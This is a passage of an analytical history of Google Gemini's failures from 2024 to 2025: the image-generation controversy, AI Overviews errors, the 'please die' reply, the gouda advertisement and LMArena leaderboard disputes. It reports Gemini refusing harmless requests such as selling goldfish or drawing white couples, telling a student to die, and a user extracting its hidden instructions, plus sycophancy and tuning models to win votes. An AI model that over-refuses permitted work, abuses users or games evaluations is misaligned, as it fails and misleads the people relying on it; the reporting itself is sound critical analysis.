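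OpenAI's condition would not have prevented Google's error. "A German soldier from 1943" specifies neither race nor gender, so a rule that depends only on those words would apply to the soldier just as it does to the firefighter. The rule also needs an exception for requests whose setting already determines what the people should look like.

The fullest account of Google's system comes from Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, who interviewed unnamed employees for Pirate Wires, an outlet very hostile to Google's diversity policies. If his account is right, Robertson's request for "a US senator from the 1800s" would have gone through roughly these steps:

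1. Gemini recognises that the user wants a picture and passes the request to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite such prompts.
2. The smaller model has learned from examples that another model generated using Google's long diversity instructions. It turns the request into several. In Solana's own example, "show me an auto mechanic" becomes an Asian mechanic in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, a Native American in a hard hat, and so on. The senator might become a Black woman senator, a Native American woman senator and an Asian American man, all in nineteenth-century dress.
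3. The image model checks the new prompts against safety rules, draws each one, and checks the pictures again.
4. The user sees the pictures but not the rewritten prompts.

This works well for the mechanic, because any of those people could repair a car, and a user who gets four different ones will probably like at least one. The error with the senator occurs at the second step, because the rewriting model has no instruction to leave that request unchanged. Imagen 2 then correctly draws the rewritten request, so a better image model would have made the pictures more convincing without correcting the error.

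### What Google admitted and what others worked out

Google has confirmed less than this. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gave two causes. First, Google had tuned the feature to vary the people it drew, but had overlooked the cases that "should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a few days later that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly", according to Mobile World Live. Raghavan's post does not mention rewritten prompts, but "tuning" could cover extra training, a rewriting step or both.

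Outsiders had reasons to suspect that Gemini rewrote prompts. About two weeks before the pause, the AI specialist Peter Gostev had posted a way to make Gemini reveal its instructions for pictures, and found that it added different ethnicities to requests. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) mentions another user who got Gemini to describe the process, and calls the description consistent with how such systems work. Neither is proof, because a chatbot can invent instructions. Robertson's screenshot may be better evidence. In it, Gemini introduced its senators as "diverse", a word she had not used, so the language model seems to have added the idea itself. Gemini very likely rewrote prompts, but the claim that it used a chain of three models comes only from Solana's anonymous sources.

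Rewriting prompts does not explain the refusals, though, since a system that adds ethnicities should still draw something. Raghavan attributed the refusals only to excessive caution and gave no examples. The Associated Press tested Gemini that Friday and found that it also declined to illustrate the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square. So the caution extended well beyond white people, although the pause had begun the day before and may account for some of these refusals. Raghavan also did not say why a white couple was a sensitive subject when a Chinese couple was not. One possible reason is that requests for specifically white people appear more often in racist writing, so a model trained to avoid offence learned to treat the phrase as a warning. Google has not said whether this happened.

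### The Musk and Hitler answer

After Google switched off the pictures, critics turned to Gemini's text. In the most famous example, a user asked whether Musk posting memes on X was worse than Hitler killing millions of people. Gemini replied that there was "no right or wrong answer", according to Kleinman's BBC article *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix*. Another user asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known trans woman, if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini said it would never be acceptable, though Jenner herself said she would be fine with it.

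Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, collected more cases. Gemini would not help promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or advertise a goldfish for sale. It also gave no clear answer on whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality rules had done more harm. The statistician Nate Silver reproduced one of the answers in circulation and described Gemini's outlook as "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors". He wrote that it was months from being ready and called on Google to shut it down.

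These examples do not all point to the same fault. An unwillingness to sell meat or write for the oil industry fits a left-wing bias. The goldfish example looks more like the excessive caution Raghavan described, since selling goldfish is not a partisan issue. The Hitler answers probably came from training the model to stay neutral when asked to compare public figures, which is sensible for two living senators but absurd for Hitler and Musk. Much as with the pictures, a reasonable default lacked an exception for an obvious case. The answers do not show that Gemini held a favourable view of Hitler or an extreme one of Musk.

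It is also unclear how common such answers were. None of these critics asked ChatGPT the same questions or published a count of how often Gemini leaned one way.

Google did not defend the answers. When Kleinman asked whether it would pause Gemini altogether, the company took a long time to reply that it had no comment. On Tuesday 27 February Pichai sent staff a memo that covered text as well as pictures. He called it "completely unacceptable" that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and he promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (Albergotti, 2024) includes the full memo. Pichai did not say in it which answers were biased or in what direction. Solana called this cowardice, and it did leave employees to guess what to fix.

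Google co-founder Sergey Brin was franker when he spoke to a group of AI developers around the beginning of March. He said Google had "definitely messed up" the pictures, mostly because it had not tested enough. He also said Google did not yet know why its model "leans left in many cases", but that this was not intentional. *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) also reports Brin's estimate that Gemini was already at least 80% better on the cases Google had tested. Part of the improvement came from Gemini no longer answering many delicate questions. Instead, it showed a message that it was still learning how to respond and suggested a Google search.

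### Political bias, haste or a harder problem

The bias explanation got the most attention. Musk, who had a rival chatbot to promote, denounced Gemini's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". Thompson argued more carefully. While the complaints concerned only pictures, he accused Google of timidly distorting history for fear of bad press. He changed his mind after seeing the text answers, because he thought a timid company would not let its chatbot voice contentious views, and Gemini's opinions seemed to him to form a consistent viewpoint. He concluded that years of monopoly in search had let some people at Google believe they had a duty to tell users what to think.

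Former and current employees gave this some support. According to Hot Air's *Former Google Insiders* (2024), Shaun Maguire, who spent three years as an investor at Google Ventures, said the pictures "merely confirmed what I already knew" about a broken culture. Solana's sources told him that the Gemini team knew before the launch about what it called "overdiversification", and one estimated that his colleagues spent half their engineering hours on diversity. These are the most damaging claims in the affair, but they come from unhappy people talking to sympathetic outlets, and Google has not confirmed them.

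The lawyer Stewart Baker (2024) went further in *Google’s Gemini Tells Us Exactly What’s Wrong with Silicon Valley*, arguing that the pictures were deliberate. Google did mean to show varied people by default, and said that it would go on doing so. But there is no sign that anyone there wanted pictures of Black Nazis, which supporters of diversity would dislike about as much as anyone else. Solana himself reports that the Gemini team regarded those pictures as the most offensive part. Better evidence for political bias comes from Gemini's refusal of requests for white couples but not Chinese ones, and from Brin's admission about its text. Brin added, without giving figures, that ChatGPT and even Musk's chatbot, Grok, would say things that feel far left if people tested them deeply. If he was right, Google's culture can't be the whole explanation, because Musk's company hardly shared it.

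Parmy Olson, the Bloomberg columnist who had exposed the editing of the hands-on video, blamed a rushed release rather than "wokeness". Dave Willner, who had recently run trust and safety at OpenAI, took a similar view. In Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, he said the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but Google's staff probably lacked the resources and time to do it properly. Google's earlier behaviour also fits this explanation. In 2022, the researchers who built the first Imagen gave social bias as one reason for not offering a public demonstration. Two years later, when Google was competing with ChatGPT, it offered Imagen's successor to almost everyone.

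Silver wrote that Vikings and ice hockey players were the "base case", not obscure requests that a tester might easily overlook. An afternoon of typing in historical groups should have exposed the fault. Either nobody at Google did that testing, which is Brin's version, or somebody did and the company launched anyway, which is what Solana's sources say. The second would repeat what happened with Bard, when senior people went ahead despite a poor risk assessment. In either case, it is fair to call the launch hasty.

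Researchers whom Kleinman interviewed doubted that more time would have been enough. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face said there was no easy fix, "because there's no single answer to what the outputs should be". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at Surrey University, thought the problem was probably deeply embedded in the training data and the algorithms. Luccioni's point is strong for a request like "an American woman" or "a chief executive", because it is unclear whether the pictures should match the population, the profession as it is, or the profession as it might be, and any choice will look political to somebody. Her point is much weaker for a German soldier in 1943, where there is a right answer that any large language model could supply. Ars Technica suggested simply instructing Gemini not to add diversity to historical subjects.

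OpenAI, the closest comparison, had the same aim and used the same kind of hidden wording, and its first attempts in 2022 also produced some awkward pictures. According to Ars Technica, after many rounds of adjustment it was mostly avoiding Google's errors by early 2024. This suggests that skewed data explains why Google needed some correction, but that haste explains most of what was wrong with the historical pictures. Haste does not explain the political slant of the text nearly as well. Faster testing would have revealed the slant, but not its source or what a neutral answer would be.

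TheWrap's *Inside the Crisis at Google* argues that the culture-war accounts overstate how coherent the company is. Solana's reporting partly supports this, despite his conclusions. His sources describe thousands of people working on separate pieces of the product, seldom together, with nobody clearly in charge. Such a company could easily write pages of instructions about diversity without assigning anyone to test a request for a picture of a senator.

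### Shares, Congress and India

Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% on Monday 26 February to close at $138.75, which cut the company's value by more than $70 billion, according to *Google parent loses $70B in market value after ‘woke’ AI chatbot disaster* (2024). Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reports a fall of 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, since the pause. Most of that fall happened on the Monday.

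The pictures alone don't easily explain Monday's fall in the share price, because the New York Post had put them on its cover by Thursday and Google had apologised by Friday. The new developments by Monday were a weekend of strange text answers and Hassabis's statement that the picture feature would stay off for weeks. Investors may have worried that the trouble extended beyond that feature to the chatbot Google planned to build into its other products. This is a guess about one day's trading, and the fall was only about half as large as the one after Bard's announcement a year earlier.

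Thompson wrote that Google should remove the employees who used the company to pursue a political programme and the managers who let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai". Om Malik, another technology analyst, also wanted Pichai to leave, but Pichai kept his job. Krawczyk withdrew from X after Musk and others dug up his old posts about race.

In the same essay, Thompson called Gemini 1.5, which Google had announced a week before the pause, an incredible breakthrough, and said the company's research and infrastructure ought to let it dominate AI. Solana wrote that even at its best Gemini was "grossly inferior" to its largest competitors, but he offered no test results, and the pictures alone could not show who was right.

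In Congress, House Republicans used the affair to extend an investigation they had already begun. On 2 March 2024 Jim Jordan, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, sent Google a letter demanding documents about how it had created, trained and deployed Gemini. Many accounts say that Republicans subpoenaed Google over Gemini, but the House Judiciary Committee (2024) said the request fell within a subpoena it had issued on 15 February 2023, before Bard was open to the public. The committee wanted to know whether the Biden administration had pressed technology companies to censor speech, and suspected that the White House might have influenced Gemini too. Goba (2025), in *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent*, reported a new subpoena to Alphabet on 6 March 2025. It concerned the government's contacts with the company over content moderation. Jordan also wrote to 16 AI companies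 that month, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, so by then his suspicions covered much of the industry.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for electronics and information technology, accused Google of breaking the country's Information Technology Rules over Gemini's response to a user that some experts described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist. He also objected to Gemini's refusal to summarise an article from OpIndia, a right-wing news site. Google could have avoided the first complaint by making Gemini decline more questions about politicians, but that would not have prevented the second, which was about a refusal.

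### Six months for a fix of a few weeks

On 26 February, Hassabis told an audience in Barcelona that he hoped to have pictures of people back "in the next couple of weeks, few weeks", Faus reported for Reuters in *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks*. Retellings usually shorten this to two weeks. Luccioni called it "a bit presumptuous" of Google to think it could fix the problem so quickly, and the fix did take longer than Hassabis had hoped.

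Google began to restore the feature at the end of August, six months after the pause. Its post *New in Gemini*, dated 28 August 2024, announced a new image model, Imagen 3, for all users, but only paying subscribers would get an early version that could draw people, starting in English. Gemini would still not draw photorealistic, identifiable people or any minors. Google said it had made technical improvements and tested the feature with better evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. It gave no figures and did not say whether Gemini still rewrote users' prompts.

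The long delay is some evidence for Luccioni and Woodward's view that the problem was difficult. It could equally mean that Google was no longer in a hurry, since another picture of a Black Nazi would have hurt the company far more than a few months without the feature. In October, users without a subscription still could not generate pictures of people, as PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) noted. Early access to the feature came with Gemini Advanced, which cost $19.99 a month after a free trial.

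## May 2024 to February 2025: errors in Search, in conversation and in advertisements

### Glue and rocks in AI Overviews

On 14 May 2024, less than three months after Google stopped its chatbot from generating images of people, it announced AI Overviews for everyone in the United States. These were short AI-written summaries placed above the usual search links. Metro Silicon Valley's *Pizza Glue and Rock Eaters* quotes the launch post, in which Liz Reid, the head of Search, wrote that "our custom Gemini model can take the legwork out of searching". AI Overviews therefore ran on a model related to those behind the Gemini assistant, but it was a separate product with its own tools and rules. Because the summaries appeared automatically, people who had never tried a chatbot now came across AI answers in ordinary searches.

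Within about a week, users were posting absurd overviews. Fortune (2024) reported that Google's advice for cheese that slides off a pizza was to add "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce. Another overview recommended running with scissors as cardio exercise. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* mentions petrol in spaghetti and a claim that only 17 American presidents had been white. Its reporter also confirmed that Google was telling people to eat one to three rocks a day, and traced the idea to The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

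AI Overviews looks for web pages before answering, whereas a chatbot without search relies on what it learned in training. In the pizza case, Google's ranking system found pages that matched the question, including a roughly decade-old Reddit thread containing a joke about glue. The model then had to write a short answer that the pages supported. The joke closely matched the question, and serious cooking pages don't warn against using glue, so nothing in the retrieved text contradicted it. The model repeated the suggestion in the same tone it would use for serious cooking advice.

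An ordinary search could have turned up the same thread, but a person who opens it sees a stranger's comment on a forum full of jokes. The summary removes those clues and presents the rest under Google's name. Google based the answer on web pages to make it more accurate, but here that probably made it worse. Most chatbots of the time, answering from memory, would probably have said that people should not eat rocks.

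Reid gave much the same explanation on 30 May in Google's *AI Overviews*. She wrote that overviews generally don't "hallucinate", because Google built them to show only information that top web results back up. Errors usually occur because the system misreads the question, misses a nuance of language on a page or has little good material to work with, which she called a "data void". Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any page discussed the question seriously. The Onion's article had also reappeared on a geological software company's website, where it could easily pass for expert advice.

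This accounts well for the answers about rocks and glue, where the model correctly repeated a source that was a joke. It doesn't account for every wrong answer. One overview stated that the United States had had a Muslim president, Barack Obama, and cited a scholarly book chapter that only discussed the false rumour. The model had misread a reliable source. Reid acknowledged misreadings in "a small number of cases", without saying how many.

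Reid also complained of a "very large number" of faked screenshots. According to her, overviews with dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression never appeared. News outlets had trouble telling fake screenshots from real ones. Quartz listed the glue and rocks answers together with one telling a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, in the same article that reported Reid's denial. Reid advised anyone who saw such a screenshot to try the search themselves. That was a poor test by then because Google was removing bad answers as they came to light, so a real one might already have been gone. Her denial is believable, but outsiders could not check it.

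Google made more than a dozen changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions that should not produce an overview, limited the use of satire and humour as sources, and relied less on users' posts where these could mislead. It also restricted overviews for types of question where they had not been helpful and added protections for health questions. The changes Reid describes mostly affect when an overview appears and which sources it can use, which fits her view that the model's writing was not the main fault. But Fortune found that the glue advice still appeared in mid-June, and by then Google's sources included a news story by a reporter who had baked and eaten a glue pizza because of the original answer.

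This does not count very much against the Gemini assistant, since the assistant did not give the advice and the model was a custom version for Search. But the assistant also searches the web, so it could make the same mistake, and a better model ought to recognise a joke about eating rocks. The affair reflects more on Google's judgement. In 2022 its managers had held back a chatbot for fear that false answers would damage trust in search, yet Google then released a feature that put false answers in search itself. Satire has been on the web as long as search engines have, but Google had evidently not dealt with it, even though the company says it tested the feature extensively, including with people who tried to break it.

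### "Please die"

The next failure to spread widely came from the assistant itself. In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework with his sister beside him when it suddenly wrote, "This is for you, human. You and only you." It called him a burden on society and "a stain on the universe", and ended with "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* printed the reply in full.

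Gemini lets users publish a conversation as a page on Google's own site. The family shared this one that way, so other people could read the whole exchange, which makes it much better evidence than a screenshot. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* describes the opening question, which is about the difficulty older adults have in earning money after retirement. More coursework on ageing follows, and Gemini answers normally for a long time. At the end Reddy pastes in some true-or-false questions, one of them about children who live with their grandparents, and gets the message telling him to die. In the visible text, he is never hostile and never asks Gemini to play a part.

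Some readers still suspected a hidden trick, since a published conversation doesn't show everything that might influence a reply. Google, which could check its own records, did not suggest there had been one. It told CBS that "Large language models can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this reply had broken its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. It did not say what caused the reply or what it had changed.

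The message had nothing to do with the question, but it was fluent and easy to understand, so "non-sensical" is an odd word for it. Randomness in the model's choice of words plausibly played a large part. Its training data contain plenty of fiction in which machines despise people, so once it has written an unlikely opening such as "This is for you, human", more contempt is the natural continuation. Even so, Google's filters should have stopped a message that directly invited Reddy to die. Earlier that year, they had been strict enough to block harmless requests.

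Reddy said he had used Gemini before without trouble, according to CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*. Presumably most other users had too. What the public saw would be consistent with one such reply in a hundred thousand conversations or one in a billion. The transcript proves that the assistant could fail in about the worst possible way without provocation, and that its final safeguard could fail at the same time. But a prospective user can learn almost nothing from it about how likely such a failure is, or whether ChatGPT or Claude would be safer.

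The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, sued Google on 4 March 2026. He alleges that two months of conversations with Gemini drew his son into delusions and "violent missions" and ended in "coached suicide" in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, and on 13 May it asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that product liability law does not cover what a chatbot says, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026).

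### The gouda advertisement

Google's advertisement for the February 2025 Super Bowl showed Gemini helping the owner of Wisconsin Cheese Mart write product descriptions for his website. The on-screen text included the claim that gouda accounts for "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption". Before the game, a blogger pointed out on X that this was "unequivocally false", according to the BBC's *Google remakes Super Bowl ad after AI cheese gaffe*.

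Experts disagreed about which cheese is the most widely eaten. McGraw Hill's *Google Corrects Its AI Super Bowl Ad Before the Game* (2025) names cheddar, while an agricultural economist quoted by Fortune (2025) guessed Indian paneer or the fresh cheeses of South America and the Near East. No expert defended the figure for gouda.

Jerry Dischler, an executive in Google's cloud business, defended Gemini. "Hey Nate—not a hallucination," he told the blogger, saying that Gemini was "grounded in the Web" and that several sites gave the same figure. McGraw Hill found the figure on Cheese.com and on the shop's own site, but neither gave an original source. Dischler added that users could always check the results and references. Small print in the advertisement described Gemini as a creative writing aid that was not intended to be factual, although the advertisement showed it writing a product description.

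His defence depends on a narrow meaning of hallucination, in which the model invents the falsehood itself. Reid had used the word the same way about AI Overviews. The distinction is useful to engineers, because invented and copied figures need different remedies, but it matters much less to a shopkeeper, who ends up with a false claim on his website either way. Gemini's line about gouda was a hallucination in the usual, wider sense of the word, if Gemini wrote it.

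Gemini probably didn't write the description. The Verge found the same text in an August 2020 archived copy of the shop's website, about three years before Gemini existed. Slashdot's *Did Google Fake Gemini AI's Output For Its Super Bowl Ad?* quotes The Verge's conclusion that Gemini could not have generated the text as the advertisement depicted. Gizmodo drew the same conclusion from the archived page. In *Google’s Super Bowl Ad Accidentally Shows Its AI Simply Plagiarizing Existing Web Copy*, Harrison Dupré left open the possibility that Google had prompted Gemini to reproduce text already on the page.

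Both possibilities undermine Dischler's reply. If the makers of the advertisement pasted old text into a picture of Gemini, then Gemini gave no answer that could be "grounded" in the web. If Gemini did return the paragraph, one of the sites supporting its claim was the page it was supposed to be writing. The first seems more likely, because a model asked for a new description would be very unlikely to reproduce a five-year-old one unless somebody had given it the text.

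The shop's owner, McNulty, was more relaxed. He told WPR that the figure had come from another website and that he had asked Google to change the advertisement when he heard about the mistake, but he still stood by Gemini. Google edited the video before the game to call gouda "one of the most popular cheeses in the world", and the shop also removed the number from its site.

The advertisement is therefore weak evidence that Gemini gets facts wrong, though people often cite it for that. It is better evidence about Google's marketing. Fourteen months after the edited hands-on video, Google had again shown the public an exchange with Gemini that probably never took place in that form. As with the telescope advertisement two years earlier, it had also carelessly published a claim that anybody could have checked.

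### Viral failures and error rates

Reid wrote in her post that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content. It would not normally include a false date or an invented president, so it doesn't measure how often overviews were wrong. Reid also wrote that the accuracy of overviews was "on par" with that of featured snippets, the extracts that Google had long shown above its results. This comparison is more relevant, but Google didn't publish an accuracy figure for either feature, so readers can't tell how accurate they were.

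The critics had no error rate either, only a collection of bad answers, some from people who had gone looking for them. Suppose, for illustration, that Google showed 100 million overviews a day. If one in 10,000 were absurd, there would be 10,000 absurd answers a day, and the feature would be fairly dependable. If one in 100 were absurd, there would be a million, and the feature would be dangerous. Social media would look much the same in both cases, because a few dozen funny screenshots are enough to fill people's feeds for a week.

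To measure an error rate, testers have to choose the questions before seeing the answers, decide what counts as an error, and count the successes too. Public broadcasters did this in a test of news answers published in October 2025. The questions also have to resemble what people ask. Overviews could do badly on a test full of riddles about eating rocks and still be reliable for nearly everybody. Good results on common questions could also hide failures on unusual ones, and the people who ask those may have the fewest other places to look.

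Very rare failures are hard to rule out, even with careful testing. If a tester held 10,000 ordinary conversations with Gemini and never saw anything like the message to Reddy, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that such messages occur less than about once in 3,300 conversations. That rate would be excellent for errors like the wrong figure about cheese, but intolerable for messages telling users to die in a product with millions of users. Only Google has records of enough conversations to find out whether the true rate is close to that limit.

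## March to September 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the user-vote ranking, and the ranking is challenged

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It immediately took first place on LMArena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. According to BGR's *Google Introduces New AI Reasoning Model Gemini 2.5*, it ranked above models including xAI's Grok 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Buntz (2025), in *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points*, called the model Google's latest step in a field where models were getting better at science and mathematics.

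Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, wrote that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". That was true of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by specialists in many subjects. Gemini answered 18.8% correctly without tools, compared with 14.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini, the best rival in Google's launch table. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the lead over o3-mini was only 86.7% to 86.5%. Google reported the mathematics and science results without the voting it had used in 2023, when it chose Gemini Ultra's answers by a vote among 32 chains of reasoning.

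Rivals stayed ahead in some areas. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in software projects, Gemini scored 63.8% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3%. Each company used its own harness, which may explain part of the gap. Google's own table also showed GPT-4.5 ahead on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, by 62.5% to 52.9%.

Opinion among people who follow AI closely had changed a great deal since early 2024, when Solana called Gemini "grossly inferior" to its largest competitors. The newsletter Transformer now described 2.5 Pro as "by many accounts and benchmarks, now the world's best AI model". Transformer was not trying to flatter Google, since the same article, *Google breaks its promises*, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. The wider public may hardly have noticed 2.5 Pro, because OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image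 generator that week, which Transformer thought had completely overshadowed Google's release.

In May, Google's *Gemini 2.5* update claimed first place on WebDev Arena too, where visitors vote on web pages that models built. By then, some users were complaining that updates had made 2.5 Pro worse.

### How votes become a score

LMArena could simply count how often each model wins its visitors' blind votes, but then a model that had mostly met weak opponents would look too good. Instead, it fits a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use for sports. Every model gets a score, and the gap d between A's score and B's gives the chance that a voter prefers A:

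P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

For a lead of 40 points, d/400 is 0.1, and 10^(-0.1) is about 0.794. The chance is therefore 1/1.794, or about 56%. Other gaps work out like this:

| Lead in points | Share of votes the leader should win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 40 | 56% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A computer calculates the scores that would have made the actual votes most probable. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched against each other. If A is 40 points ahead of B, and B is 100 ahead of C, then A is 140 ahead of C and should win about 69% of the votes between the two.

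Gemini's lead was large by the standards of the ranking, but a single user could easily have missed it. If a thousand people had each compared Gemini with a model 40 points below it on ten questions, about 250 of them would have preferred the lower-ranked model more often. The lead was probably not a statistical accident, though, because the typical error in a score after 3,000 votes is about 6 points.

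The score also depends on what visitors ask. LMArena's visitors are disproportionately software developers, and the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out questions about long documents. One released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The top-ranked model may therefore be the wrong choice for a literature student or a lawyer with a 200-page contract.

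### Length, formatting and flattery

Most voters have little time and often can't check an answer. A long answer can look thorough, headings and lists can make it look organised, and a compliment on the question may please the voter. A company can add all of these without making its model more accurate, although they don't make an answer worse, and a longer answer sometimes deserves to win because it covers more. Google itself thought style had helped. Kavukcuoglu took first place in the ranking as a sign of "a highly capable model equipped with high-quality style".

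In August 2024, LMArena introduced style control, which partly corrects for the effect of style on votes. It adds the length of each answer and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the formula that calculates the scores. Because the same models meet many times with answers of different lengths, LMArena can estimate how much length alone affects the votes and remove that effect from the scores. For example, if model A leads model B by 40 points, and 25 of those points come from A's usually longer answers, style control reduces the lead to 15.

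The correction can go too far when longer answers win because they contain more information. It also doesn't correct for flattery, because it only accounts for features such as length and headings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update of GPT-4o that users in small trials had liked, so people evidently reward flattery, at least for a while.

Meta's was the most blatant case of tuning a model for votes. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that did so well on LMArena in early April was not the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, added the downloadable version, which ranked far lower, and promised to tighten its rules. Google had at least made the model it entered as Gemini 2.5 Pro available to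 subscribers.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

At the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused LMArena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* of giving a few large companies systematic advantages. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking, and others worked at universities including Stanford and Princeton. They studied 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers.

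Their main charge concerned private testing. A company could enter several unreleased variants of a model under codenames, see how each did, and publish only the best. LMArena removes these contests from the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues went looking for the variants themselves. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 contests from the site and asked the unnamed models, "Who are you?" Many replied with the name of their maker. The method is a bit crude, since a model can be wrong about who made it, and 14 variants never gave themselves away. These are the counts for three companies, with the estimated share of all the site's data that each had received:

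| Company | Private variants found | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | no separate figure |
| Google | 10 | 19.2% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 20.4% |

Meta tested its 27 models before releasing Llama 4, and had 16 more on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google's ten included Gemini 2.5 Pro, under the name "nebula", and a Gemma, a smaller model that anyone can download. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, which leaves about 23% for Meta and Anthropic combined.

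Singh and colleagues thought the practice began before the period their sample covered. On 20 November 2024, OpenAI took first place from an experimental Gemini model, and Google took it back the next day with another experimental Gemini. A new model can't be trained in a day, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

The shares of data differ so much partly because LMArena shows some models far more often than others. On 31 January 2025, a private Google model called "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 contests that Singh and colleagues collected. A company that runs its own model sees every question visitors ask it, and some questions repeat. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

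To see how much such data might help, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model, identical except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material came from LMArena. Another AI model then judged each copy's answers against those of a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. The copies' win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. The much-quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase from the first rate to the last. Adding LMArena data did not improve scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge exam, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

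This is good evidence that a model can learn to please LMArena's visitors without learning much else, but weaker evidence that Gemini did. A small model with little training of this kind has far more to gain from it than Google's flagship did. Singh and colleagues also had no direct evidence that Google trained on the data, though they thought it likely because a high rank is valuable.

### Choosing the best of ten

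The argument about private testing is that a company can raise its published score by testing several variants and publishing only the highest result, even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten variants, each with a true score of 1,400, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variant has about a 16% chance of scoring more than 10 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 82%. On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, so the company can expect to publish a score of about 1,415.

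Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

With 3,000 votes per variant, each score has a random error of about 6.3 points, so the best of ten equal variants would score roughly 10 points too high by luck. Without those 10 points, Gemini would still be first, with a 30-point lead and 54% of votes instead of 56%. This estimate probably overstates the effect of luck, because Google's ten private models were almost certainly not ten equal versions of 2.5 Pro.

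Variants usually differ in quality, which makes the gain larger but also more legitimate. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten will score about 32 points above the average variant. About 29 of those points are a real advantage with LMArena's voters, and the other 3 are luck that would disappear with more votes.

The main disagreement is over whether the 29 points are a problem. LMArena thinks they show that the company has found its best model, while Singh and colleagues think they show that it has found the variant that suits LMArena. A rival who entered only one model could not choose among variants in this way. Both descriptions can be correct. The distinction matters less if voters' taste closely matches what ordinary users need, but nobody had measured that match very well.

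### LMArena's reply and the rules since

LMArena rejected the study's conclusions. If testing before release helped companies satisfy millions of people's preferences, its operators wrote on X, "that's a positive thing", as The Decoder reported. A longer answer followed on the site, which now calls itself simply Arena. Arena's *Our response* made several objections:

- Any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. Cohere had itself tested nine models before release in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.
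- Choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points, and the effect would disappear as new votes came in.
- The two identical Cohere models had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ.
- The gain of 112% came from ArenaHard, where an AI model is the judge, and said nothing certain about human votes.
- Open models had 40.9% of the contests, far more than the 8.8% the critics had implied.

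The second objection is the strongest. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain from private testing, and the May version of their paper still gives incompatible results, about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. LMArena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the outcome depended entirely on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen. This objection is fair, and the 100-point figure deserves little weight.

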